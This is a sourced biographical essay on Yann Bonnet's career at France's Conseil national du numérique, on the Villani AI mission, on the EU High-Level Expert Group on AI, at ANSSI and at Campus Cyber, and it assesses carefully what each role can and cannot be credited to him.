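# Yann Bonnet: career from the Conseil national du numérique to ANSSI and Campus Cyber

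## Early career and the Conseil national du numérique, to 2018

Yann Bonnet is a French engineer who has worked on digital policy, artificial intelligence (AI) and cybersecurity, for most of his known career in or close to the French state. From 2013 to 2018 he was on the staff of the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), a council of volunteers that advised the French government on digital policy. His posts, in order:

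- 2013–2015: general rapporteur of the CNNum, coordinating its inquiries and the drafting of its reports
- 2015–2018: secretary general of the CNNum, at the head of its permanent staff
- 2017–2018: team member in the AI inquiry led by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament
- from 2018: member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI
- 2018–2021: chief of staff at ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency
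- afterwards: deputy chief executive of Campus Cyber, a company that runs a shared cybersecurity site near Paris

In *For a Meaningful AI*, the report of the 2017–2018 inquiry, Villani describes Bonnet as an engineer by training who began his career as a consultant and joined the Conseil national du numérique in 2013. CYBERSEC Forum's conference biography, *Yann Bonnet*, starts with his time at the council. Neither source gives his school, degree or first employers, which remain unestablished.

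### The council and its staff

A presidential decree created the CNNum on 29 April 2011. *Décret no 2012-1400 du 13 décembre 2012* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2012) replaced that decree and set the rules under which Bonnet worked. The council could publish opinions on any question about the effect of digital technology on society and the economy. The President of the Republic appointed its thirty members, half of them women, to three-year terms on a proposal from the minister for the digital economy, who also supplied the secretariat. The ministry's budget covered the running costs. The council wrote its opinions independently, but its dependence on the government for members, staff and money became important in December 2017.

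CNNum's *Rapport d'activité 2014-2015* (2015) describes the division of labour. Members debated and voted on opinions at a monthly plenary. The president and four vice-presidents met every week and set priorities. For each request from a minister, five to fifteen members formed a working group, led by one of them. The secretariat did the background research, arranged the hearings and workshops, wrote the minutes and helped draft the text. The secretary general ran that team and spoke for the council to ministries and the press, but he was not a member and could not vote on its recommendations. People who frame a question and draft the answer influence it, but minutes and staff lists cannot show how much Bonnet influenced any one opinion.

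Villani credits Bonnet with being "in charge of multiple reports", including those on digital taxation, online platforms and the digital side of the TTIP, the trade agreement that the European Union was then negotiating with the United States. It would be more accurate to say that he was in charge of the staff work, a role he shared on the platforms report. On the TTIP opinion, the council's president, Benoît Thieulin, led the working group, and Bonnet headed a staff of three, one of them an intern. In six months they held about 25 hearings with nearly sixty people, and the council adopted the opinion unanimously on 20 March 2014. On platforms, another council member, Francis Jutand, led the group, and the staff included Bonnet's superior, Jean-Baptiste Soufron, who was then secretary general.

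According to his biographies, Bonnet succeeded Soufron as secretary general in 2015. Soufron left on 28 February 2015, and the CNNum staff list of 31 March still showed Bonnet as general rapporteur and nobody as secretary general. By February 2016, when the council published its *Rapport d'activité du Conseil national du numérique 2015* (2016), Bonnet was secretary general and Somalina Pa, formerly his deputy, was general rapporteur. If the biographies have the year right, Bonnet took over between April and December 2015.

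### The consultation of 2014–2015

Bonnet was still general rapporteur when the council took on a national consultation, the work for which his biographies most often credit him. In July 2014 the council had criticised a counter-terrorism bill that would let the administration block websites without a judge, and had argued that laws affecting civil liberties should be based on an overall view of digital policy. On 4 September the prime minister, Manuel Valls, asked it to run the consultation, both to gather material for government policy and to test whether the state could make policy jointly with the public.

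The consultation ran from October 2014 to February 2015. The council opened an online platform, built with the association Démocratie Ouverte, where anyone could comment on 26 topics under four themes: growth and innovation, fairness online, public administration, and society. It added diagnoses and proposals from earlier official reports to the topics so that people had something to react to. It then held one public day per theme, in Lille, Strasbourg, Bordeaux and Nantes, where workshops discussed the ideas that had drawn the most votes or argument online. It also offered a free kit for people who wanted to run a workshop at home. In *Transformation numérique*, Bonnet (2016) told an audience at ENA, then the state's school for senior civil servants, that the only condition was that organisers post their results on the platform. More than seventy groups, including a retirement home, did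 so.

Sorting the contributions took longer than collecting them, and Bonnet said that reading and analysing them all took several months. As each theme closed, the council published a summary of the disputes and proposals and opened it to comment. Throughout, it met regularly with the offices of the prime minister and the two junior ministers concerned, so that civil servants preparing a digital bill could follow the contributions as they came in.

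The council counted 17,678 contributions, of which 1,435 were proposals. It put the number of participants at 5,000. More than 2,500 of them contributed online, and about 2,800 followed the four public days, over half of these by video link. The turnout was respectable for a first attempt on subjects such as net neutrality, but small for a national consultation.

In February and March 2015, four groups of members, each with its own staff, wrote recommendations drawing on the summaries. The council explained in its press kit, *Pour une politique française et européenne de la transition numérique* (2015), that the result was its own view and not a digest of the contributions. The plenary voted on the text on 3 April, and the council handed *Ambition numérique* (2015), with its seventy recommendations, to Valls on 18 June. In the press kit, the council lists Thieulin, Bonnet and Pa as the consultation's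 overall coordinators. The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* describes Bonnet as leading the consultation, which is fair for the staff side but leaves out the other two coordinators.

### From the report to the Digital Republic law

Several steps came between the consultation and the Digital Republic law of 2016, which the same biographies describe as its result. The government published its digital strategy in June 2015 and drafted a bill under Axelle Lemaire, the junior minister for digital affairs. In the autumn it put the draft online for three weeks, article by article, and more than 20,000 people voted on it, debated it or proposed changes. The government ran this second consultation, and the council took part as one contributor among many. On 6 October the government also asked the council for a formal opinion, which it gave on 30 November. Members of the National Assembly tabled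 over 1,500 amendments at first reading. The Senate took up the bill in 2016, and the law dates from 7 October of that year.

The council's recommendation on open access to research changed before it became law. Recommendation 53 of its report called for a legal obligation to make all publicly funded scientific publications free to read after a short embargo to protect publishers. The government's draft took up the idea with a twelve-month embargo for the natural sciences. Bonnet (2017) recounted in *Transformation numérique* that researchers then mobilised during the online consultation on the bill and got this embargo reduced to six months. The law as enacted allows authors, but does not oblige them, to post the accepted manuscript of an article after six months in science, technology and medicine, and after twelve in the humanities and social sciences. This right applies whatever they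 have signed with a publisher, provided that public funds paid for at least half of the research.

Recommendation 52, which was less successful, called for the law to define the public domain positively, with a status of its own, instead of as whatever copyright leaves over. An article on an "informational commons" in the draft bill went in that direction. The council's diary shows that Bonnet attended a meeting on the article at the prime minister's office on 5 November 2015, with Valérie Peugeot, a vice-president, and François Levin, a rapporteur. The article did not become law. The Assembly debated the idea, and the CNNum activity report could welcome only the debate and a promise of further reflection.

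The council was mostly pleased with the bill, in which it recognised many of its own proposals on open public data and data portability (the right to take one's data from one service to another). But it objected to an amendment that would push platforms towards recognising illegal content automatically. The claim in the biographies is therefore defensible if "resulted in" means that the consultation supplied many of the ideas and made the government willing to hold a second consultation. As an account of who wrote the law, the claim omits the roles of a ministry, thousands of online contributors and parliament.

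### What he argued in his talks

Bonnet acknowledged weak points in the consultation on the bill when he spoke on 23 March 2017 to the youth association of the IHEDN, the French institute for advanced defence studies. He cited the government's survey of participants. Men, city dwellers and people in senior occupations were over-represented, 62% had a higher-education degree, and 70% said they voted in every election. He added that the law left out some of the most popular proposals, including one to make open-source software compulsory in public administration. He also said that the council had neither the means nor the legitimacy to run such a debate in the long term, which he considered the state's job.

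Much else in the talks is hard to attribute to Bonnet himself. His notes for ENA, from 13 October 2016, contain reminders in square brackets to adapt the examples to the audience, as in a presentation kept for general use. In both talks, he asks what would happen if the classified-ads site Le Bon Coin took over the work of the public employment agency, YouTube took over cultural funding and Apple took over health policy. Thieulin had used almost the same sentence in his preface to CNNum's 2015 report. The passages on platforms as a new seat of political power, and on Europe's unusual dependence on foreign platforms, also come from there. As secretary general, Bonnet was presenting the council's doctrine, so these passages are poor evidence of what he thought before or after he held the job.

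Bonnet's two talks develop the historical argument in more steps than Thieulin's preface, which touches on the same subject. Bonnet argued that American dominance was the product of forty years of public strategy. Military research money paid for Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet; a 1991 law put 600 million dollars into computing networks; intelligence agencies funded university research on very large data sets, which supported the early work behind Google; and in 1999 the CIA set up an investment fund, In-Q-Tel. He concluded that if policy had created the American lead, Europe's lag was not inevitable. The general point is sound, and historians of the internet would mostly accept it, but some of the detail is loose. In-Q-Tel did invest in Keyhole, whose software became Google Earth, but there is no record that it invested in Facebook, which Bonnet also put on his slide.

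He presented the same material to the defence audience as a question of sovereignty, which he defined as the ability of the state to raise taxes, of companies to produce value and keep it, of public authorities to regulate, and of individuals to defend their rights, for instance through encryption. Bonnet discussed tax in the most detail, putting the yearly cost to France of fraud and aggressive tax avoidance at 60 billion euros. He said digital firms made the problem worse because their value lies in algorithms and brands, which a group can place in any country it likes, while the international rules on where a company counts as established dated from the 1920s. He wanted a test for a "virtual" establishment and public country-by-country reporting of profits, which the Constitutional Council had struck down three months earlier.

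Bonnet took a gentler tone in Kazakhstan, at a conference the United Nations organised within the Astana Economic Forum. In *Intervention de Yann Bonnet au Astana Economic Forum*, he rejected the phrase "digital divide" because it suggests that an internet connection would solve the problem. He said that young people who use devices all day may not understand them, so everyone needs digital literacy and schools should teach it from the primary years. The council had argued for inclusion in similar terms in 2013. He also called the council "a lobby for those who don't have one", meaning citizens and small firms, a phrase he used again at ENA and to the defence association. The text is undated, but he spoke as secretary general and placed the consultation in the previous year, which fits 2015 or 2016. The later year is more likely because the council's diary for April 2015 to January 2016 lists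 no such trip.

### December 2017 and his departure

Mounir Mahjoubi, an entrepreneur, succeeded Thieulin as president of the council in February 2016. He left in January 2017 and in May that year joined the government as junior minister for digital affairs. In December 2017 the government announced a new set of members under Marie Ekeland, an investor who had helped to lead the growth group in the 2015 consultation. CNNum (2017), which presents the new members, lists Bonnet as secretary general and press contact.

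Within days, politicians on the right attacked the choice of Rokhaya Diallo, a journalist and anti-racism campaigner, over her statements about racism in French state institutions. The government asked for a revised membership, and Diallo lost her place. Ekeland resigned on 19 December, arguing that the council could not work independently on those terms, and most of the members resigned too.

Bonnet was in an awkward position because he ran a staff that the minister supplied, for a council that had just fallen out with the minister. He had no formal say in choosing members, since the decree left that to the President and the minister, and he had no seat to resign in protest. The presentation lists him only as the press contact and does not record his view of the affair.

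Bonnet stayed after Ekeland left. Villani's report, published in March 2018, still describes him as secretary general, and by then he was also working on that inquiry. The government named thirty new members by a decree of 29 May 2018, and they met in plenary on 4 July, as the CNNum announced at the time. Their president was Salwa Toko, the founder of an association that brings girls into computing. CYBERSEC Forum dates both his departure from the council and his start at ANSSI to 2018, but gives no month. If the description in Villani's report was up to date, he left in March 2018 or later.

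## Work on AI policy: the Villani mission and the European expert group

When most of the council's members resigned in December 2017, Bonnet was also working on the AI inquiry that the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, had assigned to Villani on 8 September. In summer 2018 he joined a group of experts advising the European Commission on AI. Both bodies wrote collectively, so Bonnet's own contributions are harder to establish than the groups' proposals.

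### His place in Villani's team

Some accounts call Bonnet the mission's general rapporteur, which would mean that he coordinated its other rapporteurs. However, the French original of the report (Villani, 2018) lists six team members by their ordinary jobs, with no titles within the mission. Bonnet is second on the list, as secretary general of the CNNum. His biography at the back of the report does use the words "rapporteur général", but for the council post he took up in March 2013, and later writers may have applied that title to the mission by mistake. CYBERSEC Forum describes him only as "accompanying" Villani. It is safest to call him a team member, though he may well have coordinated the work in practice, since three of the other five members already worked under him.

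Those three were Charly Berthet, a lawyer who ran the council's legal affairs; Anne-Charlotte Cornut, a rapporteur who had worked on small firms and higher education; and François Levin, who had studied philosophy and handled economic and social questions. The outside members were Marc Schoenauer, a machine-learning researcher at Inria, the national computer science institute, and Bertrand Rondepierre, an engineer at the defence procurement agency. The report also lists Stella Biabiany-Rosier, the council secretariat's executive assistant. The secretariat had eleven people that year, according to the council's activity report (Conseil national du numérique, 2018), so the mission drew on nearly half of it.

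Villani wrote that his team worked on the mission full time. Bonnet is very unlikely to have done so, because his staff were running a consultation on online platforms that autumn and then had to deal with the loss of the council's members. The chapters are unsigned and Villani did not say who drafted them, so attributing the defence pages to Rondepierre, data protection to Berthet and employment to Levin would be a guess. Bonnet can be credited with heading the staff that supplied most of the team, along with experience of hearings and online consultation.

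According to the French biography, Bonnet studied engineering at ISEP in Paris, a detail the English translation leaves out. The French text also says that he co-led ("co-piloté") the council's reports, which fits the staff lists better than the translation's "in charge of".

### Six months of inquiry

Philippe first gave Villani four months. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018), Villani told a parliamentary hearing that the subject was complex enough to need six, and that the extra time let his team work quite closely with the government before it announced its strategy. The government was therefore preparing its decisions while the team was still writing, which matters for judging the report's influence.

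The team began with existing work, including a report on AI that Axelle Lemaire had launched as junior minister, one by parliament's science and technology office, and a study of the ethics of algorithms by the CNIL, the French data protection authority. It then held hearings. The four-page list of people heard includes Yann LeCun of Facebook's AI laboratory, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, trade unionists, police officers, Amnesty International and the chief rabbi of France. Three of the people heard came from ANSSI, which Bonnet joined later in 2018. The mission also visited ten cities abroad, from Palo Alto to Beijing.

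In December the mission reported on its progress, and the association Parlement & Citoyens opened an online consultation for it. Villani thanked hundreds of experts and thousands of members of the public for contributing, but unlike the council after its 2014–2015 consultation, he gave no exact figures. The finished report ran to more than 230 pages and included short stories by two science-fiction writers.

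### The strategy and its money

The mission formally ended on 8 March 2018. Villani presented the report on 29 March at the Collège de France in Paris, and President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy at the end of the day. France would invest 1.5 billion euros in AI by 2022, according to European Scientist's *Europe trapped in the artificial intelligence paradox*. A week later, Villani told members of parliament that, by his estimate, the United States had invested several tens of billions of dollars more in AI hardware than all of Europe.

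Macron's government followed the chapter on research most closely. The team had recommended a network of four to six interdisciplinary AI institutes that would bring together public researchers, students and companies. It had hinted that Inria should coordinate them, and the government gave Inria that task. In 2019 the government selected institutes in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse. It also appointed a national coordinator for the strategy, as the team had recommended. Bertrand Pailhès was the first to hold the post.

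The longest chapter, on data and industry, proposed that the state concentrate on health, transport, the environment and defence, and push firms in those sectors to pool their data. Villani argued at the hearing that they would not do so voluntarily. The team wanted the state to be able to compel access to the data where the public interest required it.

### What the report proposed on risk

Villani (2018), in *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, set aside "existential threats" to humanity as purely speculative and concentrated on the everyday algorithms that rank news, sort job applications and grant loans. The choice was deliberate, since the mission had heard from Russell, who is well known for warning about losing control of advanced AI. Villani did take another kind of loss of control seriously. He told members of parliament that people might end up taking orders from technology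 because of their own thoughtlessness and their habit of fighting one another with new weapons, not because a conscious machine had planned it.

The team's first concern was opacity. In older software, a programmer writes the rules in advance, such as refusing a loan to anyone below a certain income, and anyone can check afterwards which rule applied. A deep neural network instead learns from examples by adjusting hundreds of thousands or millions of numerical parameters. A single result may depend on all of them, so nobody can follow the path from the data to the decision. The team considered this unacceptable for decisions on credit, jobs, housing, justice and health. It called for research into models that are easier to explain, clearer interfaces and what people find a satisfactory explanation. The American defence research agency DARPA had been funding the same three lines of work since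 2016.

Because that research would take time, the team also proposed a corps of expert auditors who could test a system without understanding its inner workings. To check a recruitment site, for example, they would submit a very large number of CVs from men and women with matching careers, then compare the interviews and salaries offered. The authorities could require the company to open an interface for such tests. Regulators and the Defender of Rights, the French ombudsman, would call on the auditors during investigations. This was among the report's most practical ideas. Such testing avoids the dispute over trade secrets, because the auditor needs only inputs and outputs, but it finds only the kinds of unfairness that someone has thought to test for.

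To address discrimination, the team wanted developers to assess the social effects of their own systems, modelled on the privacy assessments that European data protection law already required. Under a related rule in the EU AI Act of 2024, public bodies and some private firms must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. Impact assessments were a common proposal by then, so the resemblance does not prove a French origin. The team also wanted people harmed by misuse of their data to be able to claim compensation through class actions, which at the time could only stop the misuse.

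For policing and the courts, the team worried about the officials using the software as well as the people it scored. A judge who releases a prisoner against an algorithm's advice has to defend that decision, which may lead judges over time to follow the advice by default. The team asked for a procedure, fixed in advance, that would always make a person answerable, and for a debate on which decisions should never pass to machines.

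Villani admitted to parliament that the chapter on employment was the vaguest, because economists who start from different assumptions reach different conclusions. The team therefore recommended preparing for changes in employment instead of trying to forecast them. A public laboratory would study how work was changing and test training for the people whose jobs were most exposed. The team also proposed legislation on working conditions in automated workplaces, where machines might leave people with more interesting tasks or merely set the pace of their work.

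The pages on autonomous weapons were a compromise. France had started the United Nations talks on the subject in 2013, and the team wanted it to help write the rules without giving up advanced military capabilities beforehand. Such weapons had no agreed definition, so the team suggested a scale of autonomy like the one used for driverless cars. Remotely operated systems, missile defences and torpedoes would not count as autonomous weapons. The debate would then cover only machines that could adapt to any situation as a human does, which the team noted many experts thought very unlikely. A narrow definition makes agreement easier, but it also exempts most of what armies were then buying. The team also proposed an observatory to watch for proliferation, because civilian firms now developed the components and anyone trained in AI could turn them into weapons.

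### The ethics committee

The team's case for a national ethics committee started from the observation that legislators work more slowly than programmers. Meanwhile, large technology companies were setting up their own ethics bodies, which gave them a head start in defining the questions. The Digital Republic law of 2016 had required the CNIL to examine the ethics of digital technology, and it published its report in December 2017, but France had no permanent body for this work.

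The Villani team proposed an AI ethics committee modelled on the CCNE, which has advised the French state on the ethics of medicine and the life sciences since 1983. The committee would be independent and would organise public debates. The government, parliament or universities could consult it, and it could also choose its own subjects. The team pointed to Germany, where a commission on driverless cars had just published recommendations that engineers could use.

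The government moved cautiously, starting with a pilot committee for digital ethics that the prime minister asked the CCNE to set up in 2019. It began work that December under the CCNE. A decree did not create a separate, permanent committee until May 2024. ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum* mentions this committee among the bodies with which the CNNum's successor is to cooperate. France therefore got roughly the institution the team had described six years earlier, and its opinions are non-binding, as the team had intended.

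### Objections and later policy

DeepMind, Samsung, Fujitsu and IBM announced new or larger research operations in France around the launch of the strategy. Villani told parliament that fellow researchers feared these foreign laboratories would absorb the country's scientists, and he agreed that they would if public research did not improve. To prevent this, his report's research chapter proposed more funding for public research, less administration, better early-career pay and easier movement between universities and companies. These were reasonable proposals, although a public institute could hardly match a large technology company's salaries on the budget announced.

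The artist Grégory Chatonsky objected to the report's whole approach. In *Une intelligence (artificielle) sans imagination*, he argued that people adopt an innovation because they desire it, not because it is useful. He thought American companies understood this, while Villani's team left culture out in its search for practical results and so missed the subject of a report that promised to give AI a meaning. The report does include short stories, and its introduction discusses how fiction has shaped AI research. But culture was not one of its four priority sectors, so Chatonsky was right about the policy.

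The 2018 report is now of historical interest. In a hearing published by the Assemblée nationale, Parliament's science office still credits Villani with the first version of the national strategy. The government later asked a new AI commission, led by Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion, to adapt that strategy to generative AI. The commission delivered 25 recommendations in March 2024, according to SCAI's *Report proposed by the government's AI commission*. It asked for a 10-billion-euro investment fund, several times the total budget announced in 2018.

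### The European expert group

The European Commission published its own AI strategy in April 2018 and invited applications for an expert group to support it. On 14 June it appointed 52 people from universities, business and civil society (European Commission, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). Their tasks were to recommend policy, draft ethics guidelines and steer the AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone interested in AI.

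A copy of the Commission's membership page, *europa.eu AI* (2018), lists Bonnet as "Former Secretary General, French Digital Council". The Commission had last updated the page on 20 July, so he left the council between March and July 2018. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, distinguished between experts who applied in a personal capacity and those who applied to represent an interest. Bonnet's entry names no organisation, which suggests that he applied in a personal capacity but does not prove it. People on a reserve list replaced members who left, and neither the membership page nor CYBERSEC Forum's biography gives the length of his membership.

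The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018, with ten requirements. After a public consultation, it issued the final version in April 2019 with seven. Compared with the draft, the final list, as given in CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*, mostly merges overlapping requirements and adds one on society and the environment.

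| Final requirement (April 2019) | What it asks for | Corresponding items in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed choices and supervise the system | Human autonomy; governance of AI autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure and reliable, with a fallback if it fails | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Personal data are protected and the data used are sound | Privacy; data governance |
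| Transparency | Decisions can be traced and explained, and people know they are dealing with AI | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all | Non-discrimination; design for all |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Developers consider society, the environment and future generations | None |
| Accountability | Someone is responsible, auditors can examine the system, and people harmed have redress | Accountability |

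The guidelines were voluntary. In June 2019 the group added 33 recommendations on policy and investment, and the Commission extended its mandate by a year. The group finished in July 2020 with a checklist for developers to assess their own systems and a paper applying its recommendations to public services, health care and manufacturing.

The European Commission credits the seven requirements with guiding its later legislation, and the AI Act partly confirms this. The Act recalls all seven in its preamble as non-binding principles and turns several into legal duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, data governance, transparency and robustness. It leaves environmental protection largely to voluntary codes. The guidelines address everyone who builds or uses AI, whereas the Act bans a few practices, regulates high-risk systems closely and places few requirements on most others.

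### Bonnet's own views on AI

The group published its draft "without prejudice to the individual position of its members", and its members did disagree. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained publicly in 2019 that industry pressure had led the group to drop the absolute prohibitions, or "red lines", that he had wanted. By Breton's count, 23 of the final 50 members came from industry. There is no record of which side Bonnet took.

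Neither the draft guidelines nor the Villani report attributes a passage to Bonnet, and no known interview or talk from 2017 to 2021 sets out his own views on AI. The closest is his argument to the defence association in March 2017, six months before the mission began, that Europe's digital lag was not inevitable. Villani's introduction makes a similar argument. It describes France and Europe as already "cybercolonies" in many respects, a term borrowed from a 2013 Senate report, and calls on the state to resist the idea that technology can develop in only one way. The similarity is unsurprising, since the council's staff wrote most of the report. But the council had made this argument before the mission did, and Villani put his name to the report, so it is weak evidence of what Bonnet himself thought about AI.

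## ANSSI and Campus Cyber, from 2018

Bonnet moved into cybersecurity in 2018, the year he joined the Commission's expert group. He spent three years at ANSSI and then helped run Campus Cyber, a company with ANSSI on its board.

### Chief of staff at ANSSI

ANSSI is responsible for the security of the French state's computer systems and of the organisations the country depends on most. It sets security rules, detects attacks and helps victims. Guillaume Poupard, its director general from 2014, called it an "administrative UFO" in ANSSI's *Papiers numériques* (2020), because a single agency handles regulation, technical research, operations and strategy. It grew from barely a hundred staff when it began in 2009 to 610 at the end of 2019.

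Bonnet was Poupard's chief of staff from 2018 to 2021. In a French agency, a chief of staff usually prepares the director's meetings and decisions, follows up with departments on work they are due to deliver, and deals with ministers' advisers and outside partners. The post gave him influence but little direct authority, since sub-directors ran ANSSI's operations, technical work and strategy. Bonnet's biographies list his title and years at the agency but no projects, so there is no basis for crediting him with its growth or its handling of any attack.

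In one respect, the agency began to work more like the Conseil national du numérique. On 4 June 2019, it marked its tenth anniversary with a festival in Paris for its partners, which drew more than 1,000 people. Poupard announced three priorities there: training, better use of data, and designing projects jointly with outsiders. The staff then held three months of workshops, one of them open to the public, and the agency turned the results into a manifesto in January 2020. Bonnet had organised exercises of this kind for five years, and a chief of staff would normally have been involved in this one, but his actual role is unknown.

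Bonnet's part in preparing Campus Cyber is equally unclear. The project took shape while he was at ANSSI, and an undated profile on Thinkers360, a directory of experts, calls him the company's "co-founder". But when its first president, Michel Van Den Berghe, stepped down, Campus Cyber (2025) credited only Van Den Berghe with founding it. Bonnet may have worked on the project from inside the agency, which would justify calling him a co-founder, but this is not established.

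### How the company was set up

In July 2019 the prime minister asked Van Den Berghe, who ran the security firm Orange Cyberdefense, to study the creation of a national cybersecurity site. He held about sixty hearings from September and a morning of workshops in November, and signed his report on 7 January 2020. He argued in *Campus Cyber* that France had the skills but kept them apart. Specialised courses had empty places, start-ups could not reach large customers, and no organisation could detect every attack alone. He wanted to bring companies, researchers, trainers and state services together in one building to work on common projects.

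The idea came partly from abroad. Van Den Berghe's team and the French Treasury looked at technology parks including Beer Sheva in Israel, Skolkovo near Moscow and a cybersecurity centre in New York. He concluded that private firms and researchers should be at the centre, with the state around them, and that the site should be in or near the capital. Beer Sheva, in the Negev desert, was reputed to be too remote. The heads of start-ups all insisted on Paris itself, but the company settled in a 13-storey tower at La Défense, just outside the city. Van Den Berghe acknowledged that the foreign parks had varied in success, so they offered only modest evidence that sharing a building leads people to cooperate.

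He wrote that the site must not become a shopping arcade where businesses merely live side by side. Project teams drawn from several organisations and a shared database of the traces that attackers leave behind were meant to prevent this. But after an initial investment that he put at 11,000 euros per workstation, the campus was to live on its members' rents and the services it sold, so whoever ran it would first have to succeed as a landlord.

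Campus Cyber took the legal form that Van Den Berghe had recommended, a *société par actions simplifiée*, a company whose shareholders have wide freedom to set its rules. Bonnet told The Innovator that the state held 44% of the shares. By July 2025 it held 39%, according to *Directeur/Directrice général(e) (H/F)*, Campus Cyber's job notice for a chief executive. Private firms held the majority both times. The reason for the fall is not established, but it could have happened without the state selling any shares if Campus Cyber sold new ones to private members.

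ANSSI, Orange Cyberdefense, Thales, Atos, Capgemini and Sopra Steria had permanent seats on the board. Other members elected directors through "colleges", each for a group such as small firms, research institutes or associations. A company's right to a permanent seat depended on how much of the tower it rented. *Le Campus Cyber fragilisé* (Paquette and Rees, 2026), an article for the news site L'Informé, gives the threshold as 900 square metres, or 450 at first and another 450 within three years.

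Van Den Berghe had hoped to open in the first half of 2021. President Macron inaugurated the tower in February 2022.

It is not clear how Van Den Berghe and Bonnet divided the work. Under the company's statutes, the president runs it, subject to the board, and Van Den Berghe was president for more than four years. The statutes also allow the president to appoint a chief executive to assist him, but the company advertised this as a new post in 2025. Bonnet had therefore been deputy chief executive of a company with no separate chief executive, which presumably made him the president's second-in-command. In the interview, Bonnet said only that the two of them had been given the task of bringing French and European cybersecurity together. Given their backgrounds, Van Den Berghe may have looked after industry and Bonnet the state, but this is only a guess.

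### What Bonnet said the campus was for

In an interview soon after Campus Cyber opened, Bonnet placed it within the national plan that Macron had announced in 2021, worth one billion euros, of which 720 million was public money. The plan was meant to raise the cybersecurity industry's yearly turnover from 7.3 to 25 billion euros and its jobs from 37,000 to 75,000. These targets were for the whole sector, and Campus Cyber's own three aims were narrower.

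The first was recruitment. Bonnet said that France had 15,000 unfilled cybersecurity posts while training courses still had empty seats, the same mismatch that Van Den Berghe had described two years earlier. He blamed the profession's image of "a guy in a black hoodie" alone in a basement, and noted that 89% of the workforce were men. He planned campaigns with Radio France and on popular television programmes to present the work as protecting hospitals and other essential services. The campaigns would help if the image was keeping young people away, but would do less about pay or about employers who want experience that a new graduate cannot have, neither of which Bonnet discussed.

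The second aim was innovation. He wanted the building to encourage it, drawing on his time at ANSSI, where visiting start-ups had to leave their telephones and laptops at the entrance and so could not easily show anyone a product. At La Défense they would find shared workspaces, conferences and good restaurants. The company would also help people found and expand cybersecurity firms.

The third and most specific aim was operational. A working group of 108 companies was to pool knowledge about attackers so that members could recognise the same criminals across attacks. Campus Cyber would run crisis exercises for large companies and provide experts to help smaller ones prepare. Bonnet said that half of the companies in France's main stock index had joined, among them L'Oréal, Renault and LVMH. He argued that everyone would suffer an attack sooner or later, so companies should practise recovering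 from one as well as trying to prevent it. He also said that ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, had quadrupled during his years at ANSSI. He gave no source, and such counts depend heavily on how many victims report attacks.

AI was a small part of the programme. Bonnet said specialists in AI and in cybersecurity would meet at the campus, and listed driverless cars, connected devices and drones among the subjects they would study. He did not say whether he saw AI as a tool for defenders, a weapon for attackers or a system that needs protection.

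He also said that the campus should not be "Franco-French". Companies from outside Europe could join, but board members had to be European. He wanted to admit non-European companies because members would be stronger against attacks if they exchanged information and gathered "collective intelligence". Keeping those companies off the board would leave decisions about the site to Europeans. Van Den Berghe's report had addressed the risk that a foreign tenant might learn things it should not by proposing restricted areas and projects open only to trusted members. The two rules together are a reasonable compromise, although they protect the company's decisions better than its conversations, because a firm in a working group hears what its members say whether or not it has a vote.

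### The change of leadership in 2025

On 24 March 2025 the board elected Joffrey Célestin-Urbain to succeed Van Den Berghe. Célestin-Urbain had headed the economy ministry's economic security service, which watches for foreign attempts to acquire sensitive French companies and data. He took over on 10 June, after the authority that checks public officials for conflicts of interest gave its approval. On 29 September Campus Cyber (2025) named Farida Poulain as chief executive. She had been directing the programmes at Cyber Booster, a start-up incubator in the tower.

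In its July job notice, Campus Cyber wrote that its first three years had gone mainly into fitting out the tower and letting its offices. The notice put the future chief executive in charge of a new line of work, "Cœur Campus", meant to get the residents to work together more. In January 2026 the company published a strategy for 2026 to 2028, which it called its first since its creation (Campus Cyber, 2026). In L'Informaticien's *Le potentiel d'écosystème du Campus Cyber n'a pas été pleinement exploité*, Célestin-Urbain considered it a great strength that the campus had gathered the main organisations in French cybersecurity on one site. He thought its main weakness was that it had yet to make them a community with common projects.

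A new president benefits if the starting point looks low, so his verdict should be discounted somewhat. But the job notice supports it. The company gave one executive responsibility for cooperation between residents only in its fourth year of operation, though this cooperation had been the purpose of the campus since the 2020 report.

When he left, Van Den Berghe said he was very proud of what his team had built, called the project a "crazy bet" that had come off, and considered the campus firmly established in France and abroad. The best defence of his team's record is that the campus had to fill its tower before anyone could run joint projects there, and by March 2025 it had more than 250 member organisations, many of them competitors. He did not address in his statement the criticism that the projects were slow to follow.

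### Results against the three aims

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Campus Cyber's *Reborn* (2026), a promotional press release about the new management's first year. In it, the company describes its May 2026 paper on advanced AI models and cybersecurity as the only reference analysis of its kind in continental Europe. The countable results are more useful than claims like this.

To support recruitment, Campus Cyber manages Talcyb, a publicly funded programme on education, training and the job market, and has held events where students meet employers. Talcyb has passed its mid-term review. However, Campus Cyber doesn't give the number of people trained or hired, so the effect on the 15,000 vacancies is unknown.

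Campus Cyber has made a little more progress on its innovation aim. Cyber Booster was already working in the building when Poulain left for her new post, so the founding team can at least claim to have housed it. The larger scheme, a programme to help young technology companies grow, is due to start in 2027.

Shared operations have produced the most results. Through the Cybiah programme, the campus helped more than 150 small and medium-sized firms and 30 local authorities in the Paris region to improve their security. On 18 September 2025 it joined ANSSI, several regional campuses and three professional associations in running a national crisis exercise, which ANSSI's *REMPAR25* (2025) describes as large-scale. Bonnet had promised such an exercise in the interview. It took place three months after the change of president, though preparations probably began before then, given its size. Between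 March and July 2026 the campus's working groups issued twelve documents, including a guide to securing generative AI systems and another on replacing the encryption that quantum computers could break. *Reborn* does not mention the pool of information on attackers, the most ambitious part of Bonnet's third aim.

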